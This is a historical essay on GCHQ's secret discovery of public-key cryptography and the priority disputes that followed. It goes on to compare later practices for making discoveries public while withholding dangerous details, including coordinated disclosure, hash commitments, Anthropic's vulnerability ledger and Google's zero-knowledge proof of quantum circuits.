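*Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974), dated 21 January, describes a method that works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, and the recipient adds a second padlock and posts it back. The sender removes the first padlock and posts the box again, and the recipient removes the second. A cipher can do this only if the order of locking and unlocking doesn't matter. Raising numbers to powers has this property, because (M^k)^l = (M^l)^k.

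Williamson described the method for shift registers, a common component of cipher machines, but Ellis later restated it with ordinary numbers. Suppose both sides work with remainders after division by 23, and the message is 5. The sender chooses the power 3 and sends 5^3 mod 23, which is 10. The recipient chooses the power 7 and returns 10^7 mod 23, which is 14. The sender undoes the first step by raising 14 to the power 15, because 3 × 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 22, and sends the result, 17. The recipient raises 17 to the power 19, because 7 × 19 also leaves 1, and gets 5.

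The method is slow, because the two sides have to transmit three bits for every bit of message. Williamson also could not show how hard it was to break. An interceptor who worked out which power the sender had used could read the message, but Williamson could not rule out an easier way.

According to Cocks's slides, Williamson found a simpler scheme that autumn. It gives both sides the same secret number, which they can use as the key to an ordinary cipher, but it does not carry a message itself. The two sides agree openly on a base, x, and a modulus, q. Each side picks a secret number, a or b, and sends x raised to that power, modulo q. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both get x^(ab) modulo q.

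With x = 5 and q = 23, suppose one side picks a = 6 and the other b = 15. The first sends 5^6 mod 23 = 8, and the second sends 5^15 mod 23 = 19. They calculate:

19^6 mod 23 = 2

8^15 mod 23 = 2

Both now have the key, 2. An interceptor who has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 has to find the 6 or the 15. With numbers this small he can try every power, but nobody has found a fast way to recover either one with an ordinary computer when the numbers are large and well chosen.

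Ellis explained this scheme to colleagues at GCHQ so often that many of them thought it was his, although he always credited Williamson and they could read the reports. He corrected the mistake in his history.

### The dates compared

| Date | Secret report at GCHQ | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| January 1970 | Ellis proves that non-secret encryption is possible | |
| 20 November 1973 | Cocks describes the method now called RSA | |
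| 21 January 1974 | Williamson describes his three-message scheme | |
| June 1976 | | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman present the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in New York |
| 10 August 1976 | Williamson describes the key exchange | |
| November 1976 | | Diffie and Hellman publish the key exchange in *New Directions in Cryptography* |
| 4 April 1977 | | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman issue a technical memo at MIT |
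| February 1978 | | Their article appears in a journal |

Ellis's report came more than six years before Diffie and Hellman's first paper, and Cocks was about three years and four months ahead of the MIT memo. Some sources date Diffie and Hellman's paper earlier than June 1976. Cocks's slides give January and the text of Ellis's history gives April, though the history's reference list gives the conference dates of 7–10 June. Copies may have circulated before the conference.

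It is harder to establish that GCHQ discovered key exchange independently. Williamson wrote it up two months after Diffie and Hellman presented their first paper at a conference, so the document alone does not prove that he worked independently. He was also reading recent open literature. *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) cites a mathematics article from June of that year, but not Diffie and Hellman. According to Cocks, their first paper introduced the idea without giving an example, so Williamson could not have taken the method from it. His 1974 report had already used powers in the same way, and his August 1976 report still came three months before *New Directions*. The evidence for independent discovery is therefore good, but the date of autumn 1974 rests on what GCHQ staff remembered. If they were right, Williamson lost most of his documented lead by waiting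 nearly two years to write the scheme down.

The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* dates the work of all three men to 1973, which is right only for Cocks. Singh treats Williamson's two schemes as one discovery in early 1974. Cocks's slides agree with the surviving reports better than either account does.

### Digital signatures

Diffie and Hellman saw that public keys could be used for digital signatures, which none of the four GCHQ reports mentions. The holder of a private key transforms a message in a way that no one else can, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder did it. The title of the MIT paper, *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, lists signatures first.

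Cocks's scheme could have produced signatures. Suppose the recipient in the earlier example wants to sign the number 5. He deciphers it as if it were an enciphered message. Since 5^3 mod 11 is 4 and 5^5 mod 7 is 3, the result is 59, the number below 77 that leaves those remainders when divided by 11 and 7. He sends out 5 with 59 as its signature. Anyone can raise 59 to the power 77, divide by 77 and get a remainder of 5, but only someone who knows the factors of 77 could have found 59. In his history, Ellis praised RSA because using the same process to encipher and decipher simplifies the equipment, but he did not mention signatures.

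Signatures help to solve a problem that GCHQ had. An interceptor who can replace transmissions can send the sender an N of his own, read the reply and pass it on. In 1970 Ellis had noted that an interceptor might pose as the recipient, but he thought this would be difficult. Cocks's slides list worry about authentication (knowing who is at the other end) among GCHQ's reactions to the new methods. According to the slides, Diffie and Hellman's first paper showed Ellis the solution.

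### Why GCHQ did not use the method

GCHQ seriously considered building equipment and preferred Williamson's method to Cocks's for engineering reasons. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about 13 million basic steps for one exchange. At 25 microseconds a step, the exchange would take over five minutes and produce 1,600 bits of key. That was enough to encrypt about 320 letters if the users added the key to their message bit by bit, as he proposed. He thought special hardware could reach telegraph speed.

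The same 1,600 bits would supply 28 DES keys, each of which could protect a long message. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the American cryptographer Schneier (1998) thought that GCHQ had found the mathematics but missed its significance, and that its real uses were key exchange and signatures. His criticism is fair about signatures but less fair about key exchange, because Ellis had already called setting keys remotely a very profitable use for non-secret encryption in 1970, and Ellis's history describes the number that Williamson's exchange produces as an ordinary key.

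The deciding reason was cost. Cocks told Chalkdust that the research was meant to save money, and that a slow system on specially built hardware would not have done so. He thinks the decision was right at the time. Later developments support him, since according to his slides the first experimental hardware outside GCHQ appeared in about 1980 and commercial products in about 1985.

Williamson began his 1976 report by admitting that he had come to doubt the whole theory, because he could not prove that his method was hard to break. He recognised that nobody had proved this for ordinary ciphers either. He concluded that GCHQ could build the system with existing technology, but that the theory needed more work. Diffie and Hellman and the MIT group also lacked proofs, but they published their methods, so outsiders could test them.

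GCHQ could have disclosed the method after deciding not to use it, and its staff debated whether to patent it. According to Singh, managers refused because a patent would have revealed the work and because it was unclear in the early 1970s whether anyone could patent a mathematical procedure. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent on their own method, Williamson wanted GCHQ to block it by publishing his work, but his managers overruled him. Cocks learned about RSA from *Scientific American*.

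## How the GCHQ inventors were recognised, 1982–2021

By February 1978 anyone could read about public-key cryptography in an academic journal, but GCHQ did not announce until December 1997 that its own staff had found the methods first. Until then, Ellis, Cocks and Williamson could discuss their role with colleagues who had clearance, but not with the academics who were building on the same ideas. Ellis died a few weeks before the announcement.

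The US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of GCHQ's work. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the agency's history centre, describes two classified papers from 1976. In the first, written in July, Ellis said that Diffie and Hellman's proposal was achievable, but that they had little idea how to do it. They published a method in November. In the second, a memorandum of 15 October called "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret", Andrew Arenth of the NSA assessed the damage. He traced the idea to Williamson's 1974 report, although Ellis had proved it possible in 1970, and concluded that it was no longer secret. According to Cocks, Ellis said of the Americans' first paper, "They are where I started in 1969".

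### Diffie's visit to Ellis

The journalist Duncan Campbell (1999) writes in *Going to war over prime numbers* that Diffie became curious in the early 1980s after hearing that Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, claimed the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Campbell adds that nobody has ever substantiated Inman's claim. Singh thinks the rumour about the British also reached Diffie through the NSA. Diffie asked several times to meet Ellis, who put him off. Ellis agreed in September 1982, after consulting GCHQ and the NSA. The NSA told him that Diffie was causing trouble and looking for scraps of information.

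Ellis described the evening in a classified memo that month. Diffie had invited him to dinner in Cheltenham but insisted on a pub, and Ellis assumed Diffie hoped that drink would make him talk. They had three pints of strong cider each. Diffie became befuddled, and Ellis walked him round the town and gave him black tea until he was fit to drive. Ellis answered indirect questions by denying that he was even a cryptographer. When Diffie asked outright how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, he replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Diffie suggested that Ellis and Cocks must be annoyed that others had got the credit, and Ellis said he could not discuss such matters.

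Diffie remembered a franker answer. He said Ellis told him that the Americans had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had, which amounted to an admission. Singh puts the remark at the end of the visit, as Diffie was about to drive away, but Diffie told the New York Times reporter Peter Wayner that it came within an hour of their meeting (Wayner 1997, *NY Times on history of public key crypto*). Diffie made more than one visit, and in his review of Singh's book he complained that Singh had run them together. Ellis may therefore have made the remark on another visit, or he may have left it out of a memo that his superiors would read. Either way it was weak evidence of priority, since it gave no date or method and Ellis could not repeat it in public.

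### Ellis's history stays inside GCHQ

GCHQ had its own reasons for wanting the credit. Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis's, told Singh that managers considered announcing the work in 1984. The agency was starting to sell its security advice beyond the armed forces and diplomats, and needed customers who did not know it to trust it. It also wanted to counter the view, common under Margaret Thatcher's government, that the public sector did everything badly. Walton did not mention fairness to the inventors as a reason. Managers were close to approving a paper when Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*, and they dropped the plan. Singh says in a newspaper article that GCHQ was about to go public in 1987, the year the book came out, so managers may have taken three years to reach that point.

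In 1987 GCHQ commissioned a history from Ellis, who had just retired. *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*, a mailing-list message signed "Peter", quotes the foreword that GCHQ later added. According to the foreword, officials thought the paper would have "some academic interest" but decided on balance to keep it internal, and gave it a low classification.

In the history, Ellis carefully corrected the record of credit for readers inside GCHQ. He claimed the original idea for himself, credited Cocks with the first workable method, and reaffirmed that for key exchange "the credit belongs to Malcolm Williamson". He also noted that nobody in the secret agencies had anticipated a scheme that Hellman and Ralph Merkle published, based on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. But he called the Americans' versions of GCHQ's own methods "rediscovery". He wrote that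 he had "published" his proof in 1970, meaning that he had circulated it as a secret report.

Ellis did not complain about secrecy. He wrote that most scientists want to publish first because their work gains value by spreading, whereas cryptography is worth most when adversaries know least. He thought that agencies should normally reveal such secrets only for historical accuracy, and only once keeping them clearly brought no further benefit. By that test GCHQ could probably have released his history as soon as he finished it, because it described only techniques that were already public and did not judge how good they were.

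### The release in December 1997

In 1997 Cocks solved a problem that cryptographers had raised at a recent conference on RSA, and GCHQ let him present the solution at a meeting in Cirencester on 18 December. He told Chalkdust that he and his colleagues expected someone to ask whether he had worked on early versions of the algorithm. Rumours had circulated for years, and academics he worked with had asked him before, which he found awkward. According to Singh, GCHQ policy would have obliged him to deny it. Instead the agency let him begin his talk with a short history of the discovery.

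The foreword to Ellis's history also gives Cocks's talk as the immediate reason for the release, along with some longer-term ones. Demand for secure communication had grown, computers had become fast enough for public-key methods, and the part of GCHQ that protects British communications had become more visible since 1994, when it became responsible for the whole of government. A GCHQ spokesman told Wayner that the release was part of the new Labour government's drive for openness. These reasons may all be true, but only the talk explains why the release came that December.

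Ellis became very ill while his former colleagues were preparing the history for publication, and he died on 25 November, aged 73. According to Singh, his family knew that he worked at GCHQ but not what he had discovered. Schneier dates the history's release to 1 December. It was certainly online by 16 December, when the American cryptographer Matt Blaze recommended it to a mailing list as the most interesting paper he had seen in a while. In that message, *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, Blaze (1997) also mentioned that he had occasionally heard intelligence people use the term "non-secret encryption".

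Williamson, by then working in California, told Wayner that he had felt bad when others found the solution, but that such restrictions came with working for the government. Hellman thought it must have been hard to watch other people get the credit, "but that's the agreement they made when they agreed to work in secret". He added that he, Diffie and Merkle had worked without the classified literature, while government researchers could read both that and everything the academics published. His point applies to Ellis, whose main clue came from a Bell report that, according to Schneier, the American government had classified.

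### Who was first

Diffie accepts that GCHQ invented public-key cryptography independently, but he wrote in 1999 that who was first "depends on what rules you adopt for priority". In his view the British started earlier, ended later and discovered slightly different things. Singh disagrees with him more about how to decide priority than about the facts. He sides with the British, although he calls the American discovery wholly independent and equal as an intellectual achievement.

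Ellis and Cocks have priority if it depends on who first had the idea or a working method. The surviving papers show GCHQ and the Americans almost tied on key exchange, and the Americans were first with digital signatures. Under the usual rule, which counts publication, the Americans were first in everything.

Hellman gave a reason for keeping the usual rule. He compared discoveries to gold nuggets God had left in a forest, and asked why someone who stubbed his toe on one should deserve any credit. But he quickly added that he had shared his with everyone. His point about sharing resembles the economists' case for the priority rule. Ellis's remark to Diffie, if he made it, also partly supports Schneier's criticism that GCHQ missed the significance of its own discovery.

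Campbell shows the difference publication made with the example of a leading American designer of equipment for checking arms treaties, who first learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and began work on them immediately. By 1986 the RSA method was running in sealed American boxes buried around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Campbell concludes that Ellis was wrong about the value of secrecy in cryptography. The example only partly supports this conclusion, because the designers needed signatures and GCHQ had not thought of them. But if GCHQ had published Cocks's method in 1973, other people might have seen that it could produce signatures.

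If Inman's claim was true, Americans discovered public-key cryptography before Ellis, Cocks and Williamson did. The historian David Kahn asked the NSA to declassify documents on the subject, and a staff member told him that "the guys who did this" did not want to be interviewed yet. Arenth's memorandum makes an earlier American discovery less likely. It was an internal assessment of the damage, a natural place to mention such a discovery, and according to Bomgardner, Arenth credited the idea to Williamson.

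### The evidence for GCHQ's dates

GCHQ put retyped copies of the reports on its website. Campbell found that the agency would not supply the originals, although it said nobody had edited the reports. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory", because historians could not check whether anyone had improved the wording or changed the dates. According to a discussion on Cryptography Stack Exchange, Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, suggested that officials might have altered the documents to attribute them to GCHQ's communications security branch, to avoid admitting that GCHQ existed. If so, the mathematics and dates could still be genuine.

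A contributor to that discussion noticed a discrepancy between two of the reports. In January 1974 Williamson wrote that his method broadcast three bits for every bit of message, compared with two for Cocks's method. But in Cocks's report the enciphered message is about as long as the original, which suggests a ratio of one. The contributor wondered whether Williamson had read a fuller version than the one GCHQ released. A simpler explanation is that Williamson also counted N, a number about as long as one block of message, which the recipient must send first. Counting every transmission this way gives two for Cocks's method and three for Williamson's.

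Other documents have since supported GCHQ's account. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the NSA released a copy of Ellis's history that closely matches the British one, and a December 1977 paper in which Ellis wrote that people were considering applications of non-secret encryption. The Cryptome website, quoted in Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013), pointed to a secret 1986 NSA review that cites all three men.

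In March 2016 GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan, gave a speech at MIT urging the technology industry to help intelligence agencies deal with criminals' encryption. GCHQ published Ellis's 1970 report to accompany the speech, as The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reported, along with a second paper he wrote that year. The Aperiodical, a mathematics website, suggested that the agency might be trying to reaffirm its credentials on the subject. The second paper is about hiding a continuous signal on a wire, as the Bell engineers had tried to do. Ellis admitted that the system was insecure, and an eavesdropper who measured both the voltage and the current could defeat it. GCHQ also briefly put up a scan of Cocks's 1973 report, according to the contributor who had noticed the discrepancy. He found that the scans of the two main reports differed from the retyped versions only in formatting and small typing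 errors.

Arenth's memorandum is the strongest of these documents, because another organisation wrote it before *New Directions in Cryptography* appeared in print and six months before the MIT memo on RSA. But it supports Williamson's report of January 1974, not Cocks's of 1973. The 1986 review is the earliest of the documents from outside GCHQ to cite Cocks, and RSA was already famous by then. Cocks says that GCHQ shared his method with its allies at the time, so a copy in the NSA's files, dated as received before April 1977, would settle his priority without relying on GCHQ's word. To settle Williamson's claim to have found key exchange in autumn 1974, historians would need a letter, notebook or minute from that time.

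The dates are a further reason to trust the reports. Williamson's report on key exchange is dated two months after Diffie and Hellman's conference paper, and someone inventing evidence in GCHQ's favour would hardly have chosen a later date.

### Patents, prizes and plaques

In 1996, the year before the release, a buyer paid $200 million for RSA Data Security, the company that held the patent on RSA. Its chief executive, Jim Bidzos, told Wayner that the British announcement would make no difference to the business. American patent law at the time disregarded earlier inventions made abroad and kept secret. According to Singh, Williamson's only regret was that GCHQ had not patented the work, and by the early 1980s his managers had begun to regret it too. A patent would have put the inventors' names in the public record, though the money would presumably have gone to the government.

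| Year | Academic inventors | GCHQ inventors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | IEEE award to Diffie, Hellman, Merkle, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | |
| 2002 | Turing Award to Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | |
| 2010 | | IEEE Milestone for the work at GCHQ |
| 2015 | Turing Award to Diffie and Hellman | Royal Society fellowship for Cocks |
| 2020 | NSA Hall of Honor for Diffie | |
| 2021 | | NSA Hall of Honor for Ellis, Cocks and Williamson |

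No one from GCHQ received the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, or the earlier award from the IEEE, an international society of engineers, although the judges could have known of the British work by then. Cocks included a photograph of the six winners of the IEEE award in 2000 in his lecture slides. Both prizes rewarded influence as well as originality, and the influence on other researchers had come from the published papers.

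The IEEE's British section proposed a Milestone, an honour for historic achievements in engineering, partly to correct the record. In ETHW's *Milestone-Proposal:Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, the proposer wrote that public recognition had already gone to the later "re-discoveries". The IEEE put up plaques at GCHQ and in a public building in Cheltenham in 2010. Cocks was the only one of the three at the ceremony, and he said Ellis would have been especially gratified. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ trio honoured for their work on symmetric cryptography* mistakenly described their system as symmetric. Symmetric systems use a shared key, which the three had shown to be unnecessary.

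The NSA made a worse mistake in 2021. The Hall of Honor citation in NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the 1973 method based on factoring, and says that Williamson revised the system and Cocks designed protocols for its use. Ellis had correctly set out who did what in his history, and the NSA had a copy.

Schneier correctly predicted in 1998 that nobody would start calling RSA "Cocks". When Singh searched the web for his book, he found 1,382 pages that mentioned Diffie and 15 that mentioned Cocks. Specialists still give different accounts of the discovery. The textbook chapter *Non-secret encryption* names Ellis and Cocks as the first discoverers, while van Oorschot, in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, writes that Diffie and Hellman conceived the new methods in 1975 and 1976.

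### What the three men lost

The dates were the best-preserved part of the record. Each man had put his name and a date on a report that GCHQ kept, so the reports showed who had written what, and Cocks's claim was still intact after 24 years. Williamson had weakened his own claim by delay, as he had no journal or rival to hurry him.

Secrecy did more damage to the checking of the methods. In his 1976 report, Williamson wrote that he needed help from someone who knew more number theory and that he did not understand computational complexity well enough. Campbell points out that an academic in his position could have asked any expert in the world. GCHQ's mathematicians could find no mistake, but the methods were not tested more widely until the American papers appeared.

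Ellis lost the most career credit, because he received no public recognition in his lifetime. GCHQ also never put him in charge of an important research group, though Singh attributes that to his unpredictable and introverted character. Cocks became GCHQ's chief mathematician, and he told Chalkdust that an academic career would certainly have been slower.

Cocks told Singh, "You don't get involved in this business for public recognition." He thinks GCHQ is more collaborative than a university. Its staff will present half-finished ideas at seminars, because they want the problem solved and don't much care who solves it. Academics who join have to learn this and to do without the glory. He found some reassurance in "being in the shadows". He said this after he had become well known, and Williamson remembered feeling bad about it, so Cocks may not speak for everyone who worked there.

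As chief mathematician, Cocks did not expect everyone to make the same sacrifice. He helped set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, where academics spend half their time on GCHQ's problems, and he wanted the arrangement to let them pursue their careers.

Cocks also published under his own name. In 1984 Shamir proposed a kind of encryption in which a person's public key comes from their identity, so the sender doesn't need to look it up. Cocks found a way to do this in 1998, according to his slides, and published it in 2001. Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published a different method the same year.

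## Claims published without the dangerous details, 2013–2026

GCHQ announced its discovery twenty years after other people had published it. More recently, some researchers have announced a discovery straight away and withheld only the details that could help someone do harm. This puts their names and a date on the public record, but it makes the claim hard to check, because the withheld details are often the evidence for it. Biologists have mostly asked readers to trust them or a committee. Software researchers and cryptographers have found ways to let outsiders check part of a claim without seeing the withheld details.

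### A toxin without its gene sequence

Botulinum toxin paralyses muscles and can kill in tiny doses. Doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, which are antibodies that bind to the toxin. An antitoxin against one type generally does not work against the others. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's laboratory at the California Department of Public Health published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* about a bacterium from a baby with botulism. The bacterium made type B toxin and a second toxin that the standard antitoxins failed to neutralise. The researchers therefore announced the second as type H, the first new type in about forty years.

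After consulting several government agencies, Arnon's team withheld the gene's sequence until an antitoxin was available, because a skilled laboratory might have used it to make a poison that seemed to have no treatment. Journals normally expect authors to deposit such sequences in a public database. The team still got two papers, an early date for the discovery and the right to name the toxin. Without the sequence, other laboratories could not compare the gene with known ones or make the toxin to test it.

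Federal scientists later obtained the bacterium, and in 2015 a team at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid, with parts resembling types A and F, and that existing type A antitoxins neutralised it completely. This removed both the reason for secrecy and the most striking part of the claim. Many specialists now call the toxin FA or HA, though Arnon's laboratory is still credited with finding it. Secrecy probably did not cause the mistake, since the claim rested on the antitoxin tests, but it meant that fewer people could notice the error.

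### Protein designs with controlled access

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues, most of them at Microsoft or at organisations that make or screen DNA, published a paper in *Science* that withheld the dangerous details from most readers. Companies that make DNA to order use software to spot orders for the genes of dangerous proteins by their resemblance to known sequences. Working only on computers, the team used AI tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 such proteins, and some screening programs missed many of them. The team told the programs' makers, who had time to improve their software before the paper came out. The updated programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

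Anyone can read the article, but a scientist who wants the sequences must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Its reviewers check who the applicant is and what the data are for. The organisation sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits what they may pass on. The plan also allows material to be released once it is no longer dangerous.

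Arnon's papers gave qualified outsiders no way to see the evidence, and no office was responsible for reconsidering the secrecy. Wittmann and his colleagues also have an article in a leading journal that any hiring committee can read. But their arrangement depends on reviewers judging applicants for access well, and a scientist they turn down has to take the results on trust.

### Private reports with a deadline

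Software researchers have more practice than biologists at delaying details without losing credit. Publishing a security flaw at once warns users but also shows criminals how to attack them, while staying silent leaves the flaw for someone else to find. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) recounts how the long argument over which to do ended in a compromise called coordinated disclosure, which is now an international standard.

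The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers and gives them a deadline, often 90 days. Once they release a fix, the finder publishes the details. If they do nothing, the finder may publish at the deadline. The flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and its entry can name the finder.

The deadline stops the maintainers from keeping the flaw secret as long as they like, as GCHQ could with its discoveries. It also gives the finder a date by which the credit will arrive, usually within months, which is soon enough to help with a job application. Some companies pay rewards as well. The system works less well for flaws that are hard to fix, because the finder must choose between waiting a long time and publishing something dangerous. During the wait, another researcher may find and publish the same flaw, while the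 first finder has only private emails to show.

### Hash commitments

Scientists have long looked for ways to record a claim publicly without revealing it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a string of letters, ceiiinosssttuv. Two years later he rearranged them into a Latin sentence meaning "as the extension, so the force". The same letters might also spell another sentence, so a dishonest author could choose whichever turned out to be true.

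A hash commitment removes that weakness. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always gives the same code, while a change to a single letter gives a completely different one. An author uses it as follows:

1. Write a document containing the claim, the evidence and the names of the people who did the work.
2. Add a long random number, called a salt, and keep the document and the salt secret.
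3. Run both through the hash function and publish the code somewhere that other people will see and copy it.
4. When it is safe, publish the document and the salt. Anyone can run them through the same function and compare the result with the earlier code.

Like a sealed deposit, this preserves the date, but no academy has to store an envelope. It works because nobody can recover the document from the code or find two different documents with the same code. With a good function that produces 224-bit codes, the first would take about 2^224 attempts and the second about 2^112, both far beyond any computer.

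The salt protects claims that are easy to guess. Suppose a researcher commits to one sentence naming the program that contains a flaw. Anyone could run that sentence through the function with each of 10,000 popular program names and find the match in less than a second. If the researcher adds 128 random bits, an attacker has to try up to 2^128 salts for each name. A long technical report needs a salt less, because nobody could guess it word for word.

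A commitment shows only that somebody had a particular file by a particular date. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that, for all a reader can tell, the files behind their own codes "could be empty". The claim in a file may also be false, and nobody can check it until the author releases the file. Nor does the code prove authorship, since a thief could commit to a stolen report under his own name. But someone who copies only the code cannot produce the file behind it, and if the true author put a name in the document, its release exposes the copyist.

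Commitments can also mislead when their author opens only the successful ones. A forecaster could commit to all 1,024 (2^10) possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, then open only the correct set. The document and its date would be genuine, but the prediction would be worthless. A researcher could similarly commit to every suspicion and open the few that proved correct. Readers can detect this only if they can see how many commitments the author made, including those never opened.

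### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

The AI company Anthropic began using hash commitments in April 2026, when it announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Carlini and colleagues at the company, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers had fixed less than 1% of them, so the researchers could describe only a few. For others they published 15 codes, each computed from a report or from a program that exploits a flaw. They promised to replace each code with the report or program itself within 135 days of telling the maintainers.

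Anthropic later set up a public ledger, with one entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines the code in each entry as a hash of the finding's details. Readers see more as a finding moves through disclosure:

| Stage | What the public entry shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The code and the date of commitment |
| After the report | Also the status, the date of discovery and ratings of how serious the flaw is |
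| After the disclosure period ends | Also an identifier, the software project and the type of flaw |
| If Anthropic withdraws the finding | The code and date stay, marked as withdrawn |

The last row guards against selective opening because readers can count the failures. On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. Public catalogues had issued 733 identifiers for the flaws, some of which have an identifier in each of two catalogues.

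Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates by that date, so selection can still happen before a finding reaches the ledger. This has little effect on priority, since nobody needs credit for a false alarm, but it matters for judging how reliable the models are. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic sends the more serious flaws for review first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Some confirmed findings turned out to have been reported already, so independent rediscovery happens here too. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm's check, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

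The dates are weaker evidence than the codes. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the code or first put it on the ledger. Outsiders can be sure only of the day someone first saw the code in public. GCHQ's retyped reports raised a similar problem, but here anyone can save a copy of the page now to settle later arguments. Anthropic makes this easier by also publishing a hash of each dated version of its figures.

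Entries carry identifiers that begin with ANT, for Anthropic, and no personal names. Anthropic says a model working alone found nearly every flaw after someone asked it to look. Engineers built the system that ran the model, and the security firms reproduced many of the flaws and wrote the reports. A CVE entry can credit a tool as well as a person, but a tool does not benefit from a reputation. The staff get their public credit mainly from the April article, which lists 26 authors. Anthropic revised that list two days after publication. An employee who wanted to show a new employer which flaws he had helped to find would need a colleague to vouch for him, as a weapons designer would.

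### Google withholds its quantum circuits

In March 2026 researchers at Google and three other institutions announced a way for a future quantum computer to break a widely used form of public-key cryptography with fewer resources, but did not publish the method. Much public-key cryptography now uses elliptic curves, in a relative of the key exchange that Williamson, Diffie and Hellman found. One such curve, secp256k1, protects Bitcoin and Ethereum. The user starts with a known point on the curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times, using a fixed rule for adding points. The resulting point is the public key. No ordinary computer can work back to the secret number in a reasonable time, but in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could.

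Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break elliptic curve cryptography. To judge how soon someone might, engineers estimate how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates an attack needs. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made of hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate is an operation that flips one bit if two others are both 1, and these gates account for most of the running time. The best earlier design for a fast attack needed about 200 million of them. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported two circuits, or full lists of operations, for the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

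The same team had previously published its full circuits for breaking RSA. This time it argued that defenders need to know what resources an attack requires, so that they don't delay switching to safer cryptography, but that only attackers need the circuit. It compared this to coordinated disclosure of flaws that take unusually long to fix. Babbush and Neven said Google had consulted the U.S. government, and they urged other teams to adopt the same practice.

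Craig Gidney, who found the improvement, gave a less tidy account in Gidney (2026), *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. He had made the discovery about a year before and meant to publish it as usual, though it can take him months to write things up. Then people objected to his publishing it at all. The compromise was a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Gidney said he took little persuading, because he had always wanted to publish one.

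### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The numbers from Williamson's key exchange give a small example. Alice wants to convince Bob that she knows the power a for which 5^a mod 23 = 8, without telling him that a is 6.

1. Alice picks a random number r, say 4, and sends Bob 5^4 mod 23, which is also 4.
2. Bob tosses a coin. If it lands heads he asks for r, and if tails he asks for r + a.
3. For heads, Alice sends 4, and Bob checks that 5^4 mod 23 is the number she sent first. For tails, she sends 10. Bob checks that 5^10 mod 23, which is 9, equals 4 × 8 mod 23, which is also 9.

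Bob learns nothing about a from either answer, because r is random and he never gets both answers in the same round. Alice adds modulo 22 so that a large answer doesn't reveal anything about a. A cheat who doesn't know a can prepare for one of the questions but not both, so Bob catches her half the time. Her chance of surviving 20 rounds is about one in a million.

Alice can also do without Bob by computing the coin tosses from a hash of her own first messages. She cannot choose the tosses, and anyone can check the finished proof later. Google's researchers used the same idea to choose the tests for their circuit.

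Their proof covers a run of a computer program. The program takes a secret circuit, publishes the circuit's hash, and derives 9,024 pairs of points from the circuit itself. It then simulates the circuit on each pair, stops if any answer is wrong, and counts the qubits and gates. A standard proof system turns the run into a short proof that the program finished without an error. The test pairs depend on the circuit, so the researchers could not design a circuit around a few easy cases. If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

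(0.99)^9024 ≈ 2^(−130)

Shor's algorithm tolerates errors of 1%, so the team had no need to prove that the circuit was perfect.

### What Google proved

The proof covers one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. Babbush and colleagues calculated the cost of the whole attack from that step with a published formula. The attack repeats the addition 28 times, and each repetition also looks up a table at a cost of 3 × 2^16 gates. For the circuit with fewer qubits this gives

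28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates

which is within the 90 million they announced. The table needs another 16 qubits, so the total is 1,191. Anyone who accepts the proof and knows the standard method can repeat this sum.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The team had a circuit that adds points correctly on 9,024 tests, with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million gates | Zero-knowledge proof |
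| The team had another, with at most 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million gates | Zero-knowledge proof |
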